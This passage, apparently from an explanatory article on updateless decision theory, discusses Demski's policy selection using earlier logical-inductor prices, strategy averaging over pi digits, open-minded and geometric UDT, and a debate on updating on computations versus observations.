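1. One hypothesis recommends taking 10 on a 0 and promises 0.01. On a 1 it promises zero. Taking 10 on a 0 always pays exactly 0.01, so the record of this hypothesis never falls, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate on a 0 must eventually be at least 0.01, although taking 5 earns only 0.005.
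2. Another hypothesis recommends taking 10 on a 1 and promises 0.109, and promises zero on a 0. The predictor expects the agent to take 5 on a 0, so a typical test on a 1 pays 0.11 and the record rises. The agent's estimate on a 1 must eventually be at least 0.109.
3. The estimates now average at least 0.0595, which is more than the agent earns. It is overestimating, so it does not meet the criterion.

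An agent that takes 10 in nearly every round and expects about 0.01 does not have this problem. The criterion compares each promise with the reward in the same round, and taking 5 when the bit is 0 helps only when the bit is 1.

Step 2 assumes that the tests are typical rounds, but a designer could make them atypical. The agent could follow an irregular schedule of rare lapses, in which it would take 10 on either bit, and test high promises for a 1 only during those lapses. If the predictor can predict the lapses but the hypotheses cannot, the agent gets 0.01 in these tests and the hypotheses' records fall. The agent can then keep its estimates on a 1 low enough to offset the excess on a 0. Cooperation between two bounded inductive agents relied on a similar bias in the tests, and the criterion does not lead an agent to adopt such a bias in either case.

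A simpler remedy is to have the agent choose a whole plan before it sees the bit, though someone has to enforce that order. The best plan then has a random payoff that averages 0.0575. By the guarantee for random payoffs, the agent must average at least that much, so it learns to choose this plan.

### Letting an earlier market choose

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) describes an agent that chooses its policy for day n using a logical inductor's prices from an earlier day, f(n). The policy is a program that can consult the prices of day n before it acts. If the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n), paying is the better policy at that day's prices, and the agent pays even though it knows the digit by day n. The agent also takes the 10 in the five-and-ten case, and it one-boxes against a predictor that is weaker than the agent but has enough time to simulate the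 choice of policy.

The result depends on how far back the agent goes. Suppose that market prices on day n reflect the first n² digits of pi, and that the predictor asks about the 10,000th digit on day 400. If f(n) is n/2, the agent chooses using prices from day 200, which reflect 40,000 digits, including this one, so the agent refuses to pay. If f(n) is √n, the agent uses prices from day 20, which reflect only 400 digits, so it agrees to pay. But if a market needs a million days to reach sensible prices, an agent that uses the square root has to wait until day 10¹² for sensible policies.

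Bad early prices are more likely to lead to the wrong policy when the possible gain is close to the possible loss. With $100 to lose and $10,000 to gain, the early market's prices favor paying as long as "the digit is even" trades below about 99 cents. If the gain is only $110, that limit drops to about 52 cents.

Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principled way to choose f. A commenter suggested adding an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra layers protect better against learning too much, but also lead to more silly decisions by the earliest market. He thinks no general rule can find the right moment to commit, because finding it would require already knowing which facts the agent should ignore.

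In at least one problem, going back further may not help. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it to explore, so the agent should cross at other times. Demski sketches a proof that, for any f that keeps growing, the agent will eventually cross only when exploring. He had not checked the sketch in detail, and one reader doubted it.

### Averaging over many digits

Earlier in 2017, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski tried a method that can be used even when the market's prices already reflect the digit. The agent treats its decision as one of a series and compares strategies by their average payoffs over the series so far. The first ten decimals of pi are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, of which three are even. In a series of ten games with these digits, an agent that always pays when asked averages (7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100)/10 = $6,970, and an agent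 that always refuses gets nothing. An agent that knows every digit can still see that paying is the better strategy.

The agent changes its strategy only when another one's average is ahead by more than a set margin, so that it doesn't switch back and forth forever. Demski proves that if the strategies' averages converge and early mistakes stop mattering, the agent's own average converges to a value no more than that margin below the average of the best strategy on a finite list. The proof assumes a reliable account of what would have happened under each strategy, which is what Nesov and his critics disagree about.

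The agent no longer has to decide how early to commit, but it still has to choose which games to include in the series. If the series includes only the games with even digits, paying loses $100 every time and refusing is best. Yet the game about the 10,000th digit belongs to both this series and the broader one. Demski compares choosing a series to choosing a prior and suggests using the broader series unless there is a reason not to.

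### When to stop paying

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a predictor that comes back every week with the same digit. A fully updateless agent keeps paying forever. After two years it has paid more than $10,000 for the sake of a case it has long known to be impossible.

Demski worries more generally that such an agent may never learn which problem it faces. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to ending up in a world of lizards who richly reward agents for updating in the normal way. It may then refuse to pay on Earth, however much evidence it has that the lizards don't exist.

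Demski considers a rule under which the agent always acts on somewhat outdated credences but eventually takes every fact into account. The length of the delay determines how long the agent keeps paying. If the agent in week t uses its credences from week t/2, a digit it learns in week 10 affects its choices from week 20. If it uses those from week √t, the digit has no effect until week 100. With a shorter delay, the agent wastes less money on impossible cases but gives up more of the gains from committing early. An agent that foresees the change may still want to bind itself for longer, so the original inconsistency can return. Demski does not endorse the rule as a requirement of rationality.

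*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page last edited in May 2026, groups this proposal with others that let some credences change without updating fully. The newest post it lists is Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), which models the choice of policy as a bargain between the possibilities the agent started with. If there is no agreement, the agent updates normally. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximizes the product of the possibilities' gains over that fallback. Demski develops the idea for an agent that is unsure which values it should serve, and believes it also applies to uncertainty about the right prior.

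This kind of bargain would not lead the agent to pay in a single game about one digit. Without a bargain the agent refuses, and paying would lose $100 with nothing in return if the digit is even. Demski noted this difficulty in 2024. The outcome changes if a second game uses the same digit with the roles of odd and even reversed. An agent that pays in both games then gains $9,900 whether the digit is odd or even, so the bargain leads it to pay. The agent commits only when gains offset losses in both cases, which depends on the games it expects to face.

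A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* prefers to update on computations but not on observations. An agent that does this has no reason to avoid thinking and doesn't have to choose how far back to go. It would take 5 on a 0 in Garrabrant's game, because it learns the bit by observation, but it would refuse to pay the $100 once it had computed the digit of pi. The commenter accepts this loss because such games about digits are probably rare. Soto answers that similar situations could arise when agents bargain with one another, and that no sharp line separates computations from observations. A suggestion in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* would remove the line by treating the recognition of a logical fact as another experience. The line is hard to draw for an agent that reads the 10,000th digit in a published table. Taken literally,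 the commenter's rule would have this agent pay the $100 until it calculated the digit itself.
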